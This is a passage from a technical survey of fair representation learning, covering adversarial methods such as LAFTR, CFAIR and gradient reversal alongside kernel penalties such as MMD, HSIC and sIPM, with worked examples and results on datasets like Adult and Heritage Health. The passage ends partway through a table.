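Edwards and Storkey compared their method with the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues on Adult and on Diabetes, a set of about 100,000 American hospital records in which Y is readmission and S is whether the patient is white. They tried 100 random settings of each method on each of five splits of the data. For each unfairness penalty t from 0 to 3, they selected the model with the highest accuracy minus t times the parity gap. The adversarial method scored higher at every t, and the difference was statistically significant over most of the range. Raising the adversary's weight relative to the task's narrowed the gap up to a point and then had little further effect. These results describe the predictor's decisions, and Edwards and Storkey did not train a new probe on the finished codes.

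### LAFTR and the bound on the parity gap

Madras and colleagues kept this four-part design in their method, LAFTR (Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations). The classifier stands in for the indifferent vendor and the adversary for the vendor who wants to discriminate. As in the Variational Fair Autoencoder, the decoder receives S as well as Z.

Their main change is to the adversary's score. For demographic parity it is

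L(adv) = E₀[1 − h(Z)] + E₁[h(Z)] − 1,

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over group 0 and group 1. If h outputs only 0 or 1, this is the share of group 0 that the adversary identifies correctly, plus the share of group 1, minus one. Blind guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. Because each group has its own average, a small group counts as much as a large one, and Madras and colleagues call the loss group-normalised.

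They use a single-bit representation to show why this matters. The cells give the share of the population:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Z = 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

An adversary that minimises the log loss outputs the true probability of group 1, which is 0.03 when Z = 0 and 0.40 when Z = 1. Both are below one half, so its rounded guess is group 0 for everyone, and its group-normalised score is 0. Yet a classifier that approves people with Z = 1 approves 3.2 per cent of group 0 and 40 per cent of group 1, a gap of 0.368. The adversary h(Z) = Z scores exactly 0.368 under the group-normalised loss. The example slightly understates how useful the log loss is, because an encoder works from unrounded probabilities. Knowing Z lowers the best possible log loss from 0.199 to 0.167, so the encoder still gets a signal, but it is weak and does not equal the gap.

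Under the group-normalised score, the best possible adversary provably scores at least as high as the demographic parity gap of any classifier built on Z. The proof turns the classifier into an adversary. Rule A from the lending example approves 56 of 100 people in group 0 and 38 of 100 in group 1. An adversary that guesses "group 0" for everyone the rule approves and "group 1" for everyone else is right for 56 people in group 0 and 62 in group 1, so it scores 0.56 + 0.62 − 1 = 0.18, which is the rule's parity gap. The same construction works for every classifier, and the best adversary scores at least as high as the one it produces.

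For equalized odds, the adversary also receives Y, and its score is the sum of the same quantity computed separately for people with Y = 0 and Y = 1. Rule B approves 70 per cent of repayers in group 0 and 90 per cent in group 1. Among defaulters, it approves 15 and 30 per cent. An adversary that guesses "group 1" for approved people and "group 0" for rejected people scores 0.30 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.20 among repayers and 0.85 + 0.30 − 1 = 0.15 among defaulters. The total, 0.35, equals the sum of the gaps between the groups' approval rates among repayers and among defaulters.

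The adversaries in these proofs need only the classifier's decisions. Training against an adversary that receives only these decisions therefore amounts to adding the classifier's gap to the loss, as simpler methods do. An adversary that works on Z can detect dependence that this classifier ignores, so training against it also protects against other classifiers.

Madras and colleagues trained small networks with eight hidden units on Adult at many values of γ. Where the gaps were small, the loss designed for a criterion usually gave the best accuracy for that criterion. Results elsewhere were uneven, which they attribute to unstable training.

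### Transfer to new tasks on Heritage Health

The stronger test is whether a user with a different target also gets fair predictions. Madras and colleagues trained an encoder on Heritage Health with the equalized-odds adversary and the reconstruction loss, using the Charlson index as Y and age over 70 as S. They then froze the encoder and, on patients it had not seen, trained ordinary classifiers to predict whether a patient had made an insurance claim for each of ten medical conditions. Between 9 and 60 per cent of patients had claimed, depending on the condition.

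They compared LAFTR with a classifier on the raw records and with three other encoders. The table shows the average of each method's ten equalized-odds gaps and the accuracy of a newly trained probe that predicts age. Always guessing the majority class would give an accuracy of about 0.74.

| Input to the classifier | Average equalized-odds gap | Probe's accuracy on age |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 0.26 | not given |
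| Hidden layer of an ordinary network | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Hidden layer of a network with a penalty on unfair predictions | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Encoder trained against an adversary that received only the prediction and Y | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| LAFTR | 0.16 | 0.76 |

LAFTR was the fairest in seven of the ten conditions and only marginally less accurate than the others. Its average gap is about 40 per cent below that of the raw records, although the paper's text reports an improvement of about 20 per cent. The two encoders trained only for fair predictions on the original task did little better than an ordinary network once the task changed.

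No theorem guarantees this result, because the equalized-odds guarantee covers only the Charlson index. The probe's small remaining advantage is not by itself a failure, since illness and age are correlated and equalized odds allows the representation to keep a little information about age.

The same experiment is a reason to be cautious about kernel distances. With the reconstruction loss, the encoder trained against a prediction-only adversary had an MMD between the age groups of 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, nearly as small as LAFTR's 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, but the probe still predicted age from its codes as well as from the ordinary network's.

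### One adversary per target class

LAFTR uses one adversary for equalized odds and gives it Y as an extra input. CFAIR (conditional fair representations), by Zhao and colleagues, instead trains two adversaries, one only on people with Y = 0 and the other only on people with Y = 1. If neither can tell the groups apart, Z meets the within-Y condition for equalized odds.

Each adversary minimises its balanced error rate, the share of group 0 plus the share of group 1 that it gets wrong. This is one minus LAFTR's score, so for a yes-or-no adversary the two losses agree. They use different smooth functions for optimisation. LAFTR averages absolute errors, while CFAIR uses a log loss that weights each group in inverse proportion to its size. In the single-bit example, this weighting moves the adversary's output to 0.38 when Z = 0 and 0.93 when Z = 1, so its rounded guesses now differ between the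 two codes.

CFAIR also uses the balanced error rate for the task itself, because Zhao and colleagues want both groups to have the same error rate. When a classifier satisfies equalized odds, the difference between the groups' error rates equals the base-rate gap times the difference between the false positive and false negative rates. Rule A's false positive and false negative rates are both 0.20, so it makes 20 mistakes per 100 people in each group, even though the groups' base rates differ by 0.30.

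On Adult, CFAIR at its largest adversarial weight reduced the difference in error rates almost to zero, compared with around 0.12 for the other methods, but its total error was higher. Only a quarter of the people in Adult earn over $50,000, and the balanced error rate gives their error rate the same weight as that of the other three quarters. On COMPAS, where the two target classes are almost the same size, CFAIR lost less accuracy than the other fair methods.

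A variant that kept the ordinary task loss but used the two adversaries also reached a smaller equalized-odds gap on Adult than LAFTR did. Zhao and colleagues credit the second adversary and the log loss, which uses large samples more efficiently. This conflicts with Madras and colleagues' preference for absolute errors, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the log loss from that of the second adversary.

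### An adversary that attacks the prediction

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) places the adversary after the classifier. For demographic parity, the adversary receives the classifier's unrounded output, and for equalized odds it also receives the true label Y.

They also change the update rule. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and a the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the classifier's weights. The classifier steps against

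g − proj(g onto a) − γa.

The last term raises the adversary's loss, and the middle term removes the part of the task gradient that would lower that loss. Suppose the classifier has two weights, with g = (3, 4), a = (0, 1) and γ = 1. Without the projection, the classifier steps against (3, 3), which reduces the second weight and so lowers the adversary's loss. The projection changes this vector to (3, −1), so the step increases the second weight and raises the adversary's loss.

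In a small synthetic test, the inputs were S and a noisy measurement u whose mean was one unit higher in group 1. An ordinary logistic regression gave both a weight of 0.7. After adversarial training for demographic parity, the weights were 0.6 on u and −0.6 on S. The model had learned to subtract group 1's advantage from u, which it could do only because it received S at decision time.

On Adult, Zhang and colleagues aimed for equalized odds with respect to sex. Accuracy fell from 86.0 to 84.5 per cent, and the error rates, in per cent, changed as follows:

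| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| False negative rate | 44.9 | 44.6 | 36.7 | 43.5 |

The remaining differences between men and women are not statistically significant. The method nearly equalized the false negative rates mostly by missing more high-earning men, since the rate for women hardly changed. Equalized odds can be satisfied either by making predictions more accurate for one group or by making them less accurate for the other.

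This approach suits an organisation that makes the decision itself. It does little for a trusted party that releases Z, as the prediction-only encoder in the Heritage Health experiment shows. *FairITR* (2026), a method for choosing medical treatments, applies its adversary to a hidden layer for a related reason: the hidden layer has more dimensions than the output, which leaves more room to remove S while keeping the information needed for the treatment decision. The proof that FairITR is fair applies only at the global optimum of the adversarial training.

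### What a limited adversary cannot detect

In practice, adversaries come from a limited class, such as linear functions or networks with one hidden layer, rather than from all possible functions. The representation from the first section, in which everyone in group 0 has z = 0 and each person in group 1 has z = −1 or z = +1 with equal chance, shows the effect of this limit.

When the groups are the same size, a linear adversary σ(c + bz) behaves like the logistic regression in the first section. Its best b is zero, so it predicts 1/2 for everyone. The gradient that reaches the encoder is proportional to b, so it is also zero. Training therefore leaves the code unchanged, and S can still be fully recovered from it.

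Now give the adversary a hidden layer with two units that compute max(0, z) and max(0, −z). Their sum is |z|, which is 0 for group 0 and 1 for group 1, and a cut-off at one half is right about everybody. While the adversary is still learning this rule, the reversed gradient pulls the codes of group 1 towards zero, which is what the trusted party wants. (An adversary that had already become completely certain would send back almost no gradient.)

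The adversary's loss matters as well as its model class. A linear rule that predicts group 1 whenever z exceeds one half is right about all of group 0 and half of group 1, so it is 75 per cent accurate. A linear adversary trained with log loss never learns this rule, because the rule is confidently wrong about everyone at z = −1. The rule scores 0.5 under LAFTR's loss, so training with that loss can lead the adversary to it.

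The bound of 0.5 in the toy example is only a partial guarantee. Edwards and Storkey prove that a classifier's parity gap cannot exceed the best score within a class of adversaries, provided that the class contains the classifier and its mirror image. The bound holds for every user who applies a single cut-off to z, but not for a user who approves people when |z| exceeds one half, which produces a gap of 1. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that, in their own method, an adversary restricted to linear functions guarantees only that no linear relationship remains.

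A trusted party could respond by choosing a very rich class of adversaries. A richer class covers more users, but it also widens the margin of error between the score on a sample and the true score in the population. For a given class, that margin shrinks only as the sample grows.

### Recovering race, gender and age from text

A sufficiently rich adversary can still fail, because the encoder is trained to defeat only that adversary. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on about 166,000 tweets labelled for race and 160,000 labelled for gender and age. Race was estimated from each user's dialect and location. The tasks were to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that neither task correlated with the attributes and chance was 50 per cent.

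They trained an encoder against an adversary through a gradient reversal layer until the adversary's accuracy hovered around 50 per cent. They then froze the encoder and trained an attacker, a new network with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
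|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4, 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2, 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5, 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7, 72.5 |

Adversarial training reduced the attacker's advantage over chance in predicting race by 59 per cent in the sentiment task and 39 per cent in the mention task. The reduction was only 16 per cent for gender and 22 per cent for age. The attackers' advantage is small in absolute terms, but with 10,000 test tweets it is far too large to be noise.

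The only difference between the adversary and the attacker is that the attacker trains after the encoder is frozen. Suppose an encoder gives group 1 the code +1 and group 0 the code −1, and the adversary learns to guess group 1 for positive codes. If the encoder then swaps the signs, the adversary is wrong about everyone until it relearns. If this repeats over many rounds, the adversary's accuracy averages 50 per cent, even though the code always reveals S completely. An attacker can recover S because the frozen encoder no longer swaps the signs.

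Elazar and Goldberg did not establish that this happened in their models, but they ruled out overfitting to the training tweets. The attacker for race did better on 166,000 new tweets, with 59.7 per cent accuracy. They also found that the tweets nearly all attackers classified the same way contained rarer words, probably because rare words received too few updates during training to lose their association with one group.

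They advise ignoring the adversary's accuracy and training an external attacker afterwards, preferably on unseen data. Luo and colleagues base a certificate for the parity gap on this principle. The result also depends on the attacker's design. *FairNVT* (2026), which protects image representations with noise instead of an adversary, found that attackers with more hidden layers recovered more of the sensitive attribute.

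### Stronger and more numerous adversaries

To strengthen the adversary, Elazar and Goldberg enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. The largest version worked best for gender, 500 units worked best for age, and for race on the sentiment task no size beat the original 300. Raising the adversary's weight usually helped for gender and age but not for race, and at a weight of 5 the sentiment classifier never exceeded 50 per cent accuracy.

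They also trained several adversaries at once, each from a different random starting point. On the sentiment task, the attacker predicted race with 57.4 per cent accuracy after training with two adversaries, slightly higher than with one, and 54.8 per cent with five. With five, the classifier did not improve during the first five passes through the data, and with ten it did not train at all. No setting was best in every case, and none removed the attributes completely.

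Several adversaries help little if they all learn the same thing. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty that grows when the hidden layers of two adversaries overlap. They predicted sentiment from tweets, with dialect as a proxy for race. Eighty per cent of the training data matched one dialect with happy tweets and the other with sad ones, while the test data were balanced. The results in per cent, averaged over ten runs, were:

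| | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Race predicted from hidden layer | Race predicted from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6 | 31.8 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Three adversaries | 74.1 | 12.0 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 8.4 | 84.5 | 61.1 |

Using diverse adversaries cut the gap in true positive rates and halved its variation between runs. Accuracy rose because using dialect as a shortcut does not work on balanced data. But a linear classifier could still predict race from the hidden layer almost as well as before, so a trusted party that released this layer would have done little to hide people's race. Han and colleagues blame this partly on freezing the large pretrained model that made up most of the encoder, which meant the adversary could change only the two layers on top of it.

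### Keeping the training stable

Adversarial training can fail when the adversary is too strong or too weak. Edwards and Storkey explain that a very good adversary gives the encoder weak gradients, while a very poor one gives it uninformative gradients. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy passed 90 per cent and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60 per cent, which sometimes helped. Zhang and colleagues, who call the method "often touchy", had to increase the adversary's weight with the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the step size. Before they did this, their models tended to settle closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. *Adversarial Fair Multi-View Clustering* (2025) also increases the strength of the gradient reversal on a schedule, following an S-shaped curve.

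Another remedy, MaxEnt-ARL, changes the encoder's objective. As *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) describes it, the encoder maximises the entropy of the adversary's prediction instead of minimising its accuracy. An encoder that keeps swapping the signs of its codes does not improve this objective, because a confidently wrong prediction has low entropy. Entropy is highest when the adversary predicts one half for everyone. The linear adversary in the toy example also predicts one half, so the change does not help with dependence that the adversary cannot represent. The same paper gives instability and the lack of formal guarantees as the reasons researchers have looked for alternatives to adversaries.

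Researchers were still reporting leakage in 2026. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) predicted the age of mice from gene activity and trained an adversary to remove attributes such as the dataset that a sample came from. The adversary's loss rose and levelled off during training, which suggested that the attributes had been removed, but a logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about them. A heavier adversarial weight reduced the leakage in most cases, but not steadily. Paul and colleagues suggest two explanations for the leakage, the adversary's limited capacity and the correlation between the attributes and the target.

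Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, compare adversarial training with removing gendered words from the text. They used nine language models to turn the biographies in 24,000 synthetic CVs into vectors. A classifier given these vectors and the structured CV data predicted gender with 97 to 99.5 per cent accuracy. On a version of the biographies without names, pronouns and titles, it still reached 75 to 80 per cent. Adversarial training with gradient reversal improved fairness mainly on the original biographies, and they conclude that it complements the removal of gendered words but cannot replace it.

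Some recent papers object that adversarial training, when it succeeds, also removes useful information. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that gradient reversal treats all information about the group as undesirable, whether it is a misleading shortcut or a real clinical sign. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) raises the same concern about recommender systems, where tastes that correlate with age or sex also make recommendations useful. Conditioning on Y, as LAFTR's equalized-odds loss and CFAIR do, partly answers this objection because the encoder may then keep information about S that the target Y also carries.

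Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Concept Removal*, fit a linear adversary almost exactly at each step, instead of updating it gradually, and calculate how its solution would change if the encoder changed. Training the encoder on the solved adversary's loss would reproduce the usual alternating procedure, so they instead penalise the squared size of the adversary's weights. They also place adversaries at several layers. When trained on images of handwritten digits with stripes whose angle revealed the digit, one network with a single adversary near the output reached only 84 per cent accuracy on digits without stripes. Adding an adversary at its widest layer raised this to about 98 per cent.

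This penalty also fails on the toy representation, because the best linear adversary there has a weight of zero. Kernel methods can also solve for the adversary exactly, without restricting it to linear functions of Z.

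## Kernel measures of dependence as a training penalty

Kernel methods replace the adversary with a formula that computes, from a batch of codes and their group labels, how strongly the codes depend on S. The encoder learns to lower that number, and there is no second network to train.

Write k(a, b) for a kernel's score of how similar two points are. The linear kernel multiplies them, so k(a, b) = ab when the points are single numbers. The Gaussian kernel is

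k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2ℓ²)).

The kernel equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two points must be to count as dissimilar.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The **maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares similarity within groups with similarity across groups. Draw two people at random from group 0, with codes Z₀ and Z₀′, and two from group 1, with codes Z₁ and Z₁′. Then

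MMD² = E[k(Z₀, Z₀′)] + E[k(Z₁, Z₁′)] − 2 E[k(Z₀, Z₁)].

If the groups have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

In the earlier toy representation, group 0 is at z = 0 and group 1 is split evenly between z = −1 and z = +1. With a Gaussian kernel and ℓ = 1, two members of group 0 always have similarity 1. Two members of group 1 coincide half the time and otherwise lie 2 apart, where the similarity is 0.135, so their average similarity is 0.568. Members of different groups always lie 1 apart, with similarity 0.607. The squared MMD is therefore 1 + 0.568 − 1.213 = 0.355. With the linear kernel, all three averages are zero, and so is the MMD, because that kernel compares only the groups' means.

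A second definition of the MMD shows what it has in common with an adversary. Every kernel has a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, in which each function has a size, or norm. The MMD is the largest difference between the groups' average outputs that any function in this space with norm at most 1 can produce. In the toy case, the best such function outputs 0.661 at z = 0 and 0.065 at z = ±1, a difference of 0.596, which is the square root of 0.355. An adversary has to search for its best function, whereas the kernel formula gives the largest difference directly.

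Integral probability metrics are distances that take the largest difference over some class of functions. The total variation distance is also one, and it exactly matches the largest parity gap. However, it trains badly as a penalty because its gradient vanishes when the groups' codes do not overlap, as Ni and Huo (2025) explain in *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*. In the toy case, the total variation distance is 1 whether group 1 sits at ±1 or at ±0.1, so a small move towards group 0 does not reduce the penalty. The MMD decreases smoothly as group 1 moves towards group 0.

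### The choice of kernel and length-scale

A kernel is **characteristic** if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the linear kernel and the quadratic kernel (1 + ab)² are not. The quadratic kernel detects more differences than the linear kernel because it compares variances as well as means, so it gives the toy groups a squared MMD of 1. But it gives zero for any two groups with the same mean and variance, even if their shapes differ.

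A characteristic kernel guarantees only that the MMD is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. How large the MMD is otherwise, and how much it helps training, depends on the kernel's length-scale. In the table below, the slope is the rate at which the squared MMD falls as the two halves of group 1 start to move towards zero.

| Length-scale ℓ | Squared MMD | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.50 | practically 0 |
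| 1 | 0.355 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.00007 | 0.0003 |

At ℓ = 0.1, the kernel gives the same low similarity to any two people whose representations differ, so the distance is large but the encoder gets no gradient for reducing it. At ℓ = 10, the kernel gives every pair a similarity close to the maximum.

Keeping ℓ = 1 and dividing every code by 10 gives the same 0.00007 as the last row, because only the ratio of distance to length-scale matters. The encoder can therefore nearly eliminate the penalty by shrinking its codes, and a user who approves people with |z| above 0.05 still gets a parity gap of 1. This is one way a probe can predict S well despite a tiny MMD like those in the Heritage Health experiment. Researchers can guard against it by fixing the scale of the codes or by tying ℓ to the typical distance between them.

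### Estimating the distance from a batch

Nobody has the true distributions, so training uses averages over a batch. Ni and Huo (2024), in *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics*, set out the usual estimates. For m codes from group 0 and n from group 1, the unbiased estimate is

Σ k(z₀ᵢ, z₀ⱼ) / (m(m − 1)) + Σ k(z₁ᵢ, z₁ⱼ) / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ k(z₀ᵢ, z₁ⱼ) / (mn),

where the first two sums skip the pairs in which i = j. The biased estimate includes those pairs and divides by m² and n² instead.

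Suppose a batch holds two people from each toy group. Half the time, the two from group 1 have opposite codes, and the unbiased estimate is 1 + 0.135 − 1.213 = −0.078. The estimate can be negative even though the squared distance itself cannot. The other half of the time, the two have the same code and the estimate is 0.787. These average to 0.355, the true value. The biased estimate is 0.355 in the first case and 0.787 in the second, which average to 0.571. It is too high because it includes each person's perfect similarity to themselves, and this bias shrinks as batches grow.

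Training creates a further problem because it changes the encoder in whatever way lowers the estimate, including by fitting chance patterns in the sample. An error bound for one fixed encoder is therefore not enough. Ni and Huo prove a bound that holds at once for every encoder in a class of limited complexity, such as neural networks of bounded size.

A kernel penalty compares every pair of examples in a batch. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Fairness via Independence* that the computation therefore grows with the square of the batch size. A batch of 1,024 people requires about a million comparisons, which a graphics processor handles easily, but using all 45,222 records of the Adult dataset would require about two billion at every training step.

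### HSIC and the weight of a small minority

The MMD compares two groups. The **Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC)** measures dependence between any two variables, so S can also have many categories or be a number such as age. It uses one kernel for Z and another for S. In terms of the functions α and β that form a basis of the two kernels' function spaces,

HSIC(Z, S) = Σ_α Σ_β Cov²(α(Z), β(S)).

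With characteristic kernels it is zero only if Z and S are independent. The estimate from n people is

tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

where K holds the similarities between every pair of codes, L holds the similarities between every pair of S values, and H is the matrix that subtracts averages from rows and columns. The trace multiplies each pair's centred similarity in Z by its centred similarity in S and adds up the products. It is large when people who share a value of S also have similar codes.

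For a binary S there is a simple link between the two measures. Let the kernel on S be linear, let p₀ and p₁ be the groups' shares of the population, and let μ₀ and μ₁ be the groups' average kernel features. The overall average is p₀μ₀ + p₁μ₁, so the covariance between the features and S is

p₁μ₁ − p₁(p₀μ₀ + p₁μ₁) = p₀p₁(μ₁ − μ₀).

HSIC is the squared length of this vector, and the squared length of μ₁ − μ₀ is the squared MMD. Hence

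HSIC = p₀² p₁² · MMD².

The factor makes a big difference when one group is small. Here is the toy representation again, with the same codes in every row:

| Share of the smaller group | p₀²p₁² | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.0625 | 0.0222 |
| 20 per cent | 0.0256 | 0.0091 |
| 5 per cent | 0.0023 | 0.0008 |

The codes reveal S completely in all three cases, but the penalty is about 28 times weaker with a 5 per cent minority than with equal groups. (If S enters as one indicator per group, both values double and the ratio stays the same.) A trusted party that tunes the penalty's weight on balanced data and then applies it to a population with a small minority will protect that minority much less than it expects. Penalising the MMD directly avoids this factor, but the estimate is still noisy because a batch of 128 contains only about six members of a 5 per cent group.

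Distance covariance, a close relative of HSIC, has no length-scale. It uses distances between pairs of people instead of kernel similarities, and it equals HSIC for a particular choice of kernel. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (Zhou, Ip and Huang, 2025) trains an encoder to raise the distance covariance between Z and Y and lower the one between Z and S, with a weight α that balances the two. A third term pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution, which also prevents the encoder from shrinking them.

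Zhou and colleagues work out what this should achieve in a linear case. Suppose a record has two independent standard normal features, x₁ and x₂, where S depends on x₁ and Y depends on x₁ + x₂. The best representation that reveals nothing about S is x₂ alone. In general, the solution takes the directions that matter for Y and removes their projection onto the directions that matter for S. If Y and S are independent, nothing useful has to be removed, and they prove that one representation is optimal for every α.

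### Exact solutions

Even with an exact penalty, an encoder trained by gradient descent may settle on a poor solution. In *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021) found a version of the problem that can be solved with a single matrix calculation.

Their encoder is itself a kernel function. Each coordinate of the code is a weighted sum of the person's similarities to the n training records, Zⱼ = Σᵢ θⱼᵢ k(xᵢ, X), and the weights θ are all there is to learn. The coordinates have to be uncorrelated and have unit variance, apart from a small correction with weight γ that keeps the calculation stable. This costs nothing in principle, because an invertible function turns any code from such an encoder into one of this form. Finally, they simplify HSIC by applying functions to S but not to Z:

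Dep(Z, S) = Σⱼ Σ_β Cov²(Zⱼ, β(S)).

The encoder should maximise (1 − λ) Dep(Z, Y) − λ Dep(Z, S). The answer comes from a generalised eigenvalue problem,

[(1 − λ) C_Y − λ C_S] u = τ (C_X + γI) u,

where C_X contains the covariances among the kernel features, and C_Y and C_S describe how those features vary with Y and with S. Each eigenvector u gives the weights of one coordinate, and its eigenvalue τ is the amount that the coordinate adds to the objective. The best code therefore uses exactly the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are not negative, so the calculation also determines how many dimensions the code should have.

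A case with two uncorrelated features of unit variance shows the effect. Let x₁ and x₂ each have a covariance of 0.3 with Y, and let x₁ have a covariance of 0.4 with S while x₂ has none. With γ = 0, the leading eigenvector changes with λ as follows:

| λ | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Covariance with Y | Covariance with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
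| 0.9 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

At λ = 0.5, the second eigenvalue is −0.055, so adding a second coordinate would worsen the objective, and the best code is one-dimensional.

The calculation takes time proportional to n³ for n records. Sadeghi and colleagues reduce this by replacing the kernel with random Fourier features, which are cosines of random projections of x. The inner product of two records' features approximates the Gaussian kernel. With d features, the main step takes time proportional to d³, and d can be far smaller than n. The researchers consider kernels unsuitable for raw photographs, so for CelebA they first trained an ordinary image network and gave its 256 output features to the kernel encoder.

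The method's weak point is its simplified measure, Dep. Full HSIC would apply a second kernel to the output of the first, which would rule out the exact solution. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that the simplification loses little, because a code with few dimensions built from many records is approximately normal, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. In their experiments, Dep closely tracked a full kernel measure of dependence. But the argument also requires S to be normal, which a binary S cannot be. For a binary S, Dep compares only the groups' mean codes, and it is zero for the toy representation. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that when normality fails, Dep captures only whether the mean of Z changes with S.

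Their own synthetic example shows the opposite weakness, in adversaries that minimise squared error. Part of S is the sine of an angle, and the record contains the cosine. The cosine determines the size of the sine, but its sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. The best guess under squared error is therefore always zero, and the adversary learns nothing even though Z and S are dependent. Dep detects the dependence because it also considers functions such as S².

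Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, extended the method in a system called U-FaTE. A neural network extracts features from raw images, the exact solver turns those features into a fair code, and the two parts train together. For equalized odds, U-FaTE computes the dependence on S within each value of Y, which the earlier method could not do. The paper also reports that the earlier method did not cover the whole range from full accuracy to full fairness, although it came closest to the paper's new estimate for demographic parity.

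U-FaTE is mainly useful as a benchmark. Training it with many values of λ gives an estimated curve of the best accuracy any encoder could reach at each level of fairness on a given dataset. Dehdashtian and colleagues compared more than 1,000 pretrained models with this curve, and most fell well short of it. The estimate depends on the quality of the solver, so a better method could still shift the curve.

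An exact calculation can also clean a representation after it has been learned. KINDER, the method of Mogharabin and colleagues, converts each code into random Fourier features, averages them for each group, and projects out the directions in which the averages differ. In its simplest form, it equalises only the groups' mean features, so other differences can remain. In the toy example, the cleaned code for z = 0 lies exactly halfway between the cleaned codes for z = −1 and z = +1, which are still distinct. Group 1 therefore still sits on either side of group 0, and a non-linear classifier can separate them. Mogharabin and colleagues offer higher-order versions that also remove differences in covariance, and their guarantee for all classifiers assumes an affine model of how the groups differ.

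### A metric with one sigmoid

*Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, from 2022, chooses a much smaller class of functions than a kernel does. *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric* (2022) introduces the sigmoid integral probability metric, or sIPM, which is

max over θ and c of |E₀[σ(θ·Z + c)] − E₁[σ(θ·Z + c)]|,

where σ is the logistic function. Each candidate function is a single artificial neuron, so the search for the best one involves only one weight per dimension of Z and an offset c. There is still an inner maximisation, as in adversarial training, but a tiny one, and the paper reports that training is numerically stable.

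Although this class is simple, the metric is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions. When θ is large, the neuron becomes a step that outputs 1 on one side of a boundary and 0 on the other, so the metric can be zero only if every half-space contains equal shares of both groups. Two distributions that agree on every half-space are identical. In the toy case, a steep step at z = 0.5 outputs 0 for group 0 and 1 for half of group 1, and the metric is 0.5. A linear adversary gets the same score there under LAFTR's loss.

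The paper proves that a small sIPM limits the parity gap for a large class of prediction models, including functions in the Gaussian kernel's space. The gap can still exceed the sIPM, as it does for the toy classifier that approves whenever |z| exceeds 0.5, which has a gap of 1. Any bounded, increasing function can replace the logistic function in the sIPM with similar guarantees. The method's clearest gains over its competitors came when the encoder was trained without labels of Y.

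### Kernel penalties for equalized odds

All the penalties above, except U-FaTE's conditional version, aim to make Z independent of S. As we saw with Rule B, this does not guarantee equalized odds, and *Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) points out that the violation can be as large as possible. Let Z and S be independent fair coins, and let Y = 1 exactly when they match. If a user predicts Y with Z, then among people with Y = 1, everyone in group 1 gets a positive prediction and nobody in group 0 does. The true positive rates are therefore 1 and 0, the largest possible gap.

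In this example Z alone is also useless for predicting Y. Shen and colleagues prove that, in general, the gaps in seven fairness measures, including equalized odds, shrink as a representation separates the two values of Y better and reveals less about S. For a trusted party that does not know its users' tasks, they therefore combine an MMD penalty with self-supervised training, which makes the encoder keep as much general information about each record as it can.

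When Y and S are related, the conflict shows up in ordinary data. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on Adult with sex as S:

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Demographic parity gap (points) | Gap in true positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| MMD on the hidden layer | 81.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| HSIC on the predictions | 82.9 | 2.7 | 18.5 |

Both penalties nearly closed the parity gap, and both doubled the gap between men and women with high incomes.

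Ni and Huo adapt the MMD to equalized odds by reweighting. They give both groups the mix of Y values found in group 0 and then take the MMD between the reweighted groups. In the lending example, group 0 is 60 per cent repayers, so group 1's repayers count for 60 per cent instead of 30. Let the representation be a lending rule's yes-or-no decision. With a linear kernel, the MMD is then simply the difference between approval rates:

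| | Ordinary MMD | Reweighted MMD |
|---|---|---|
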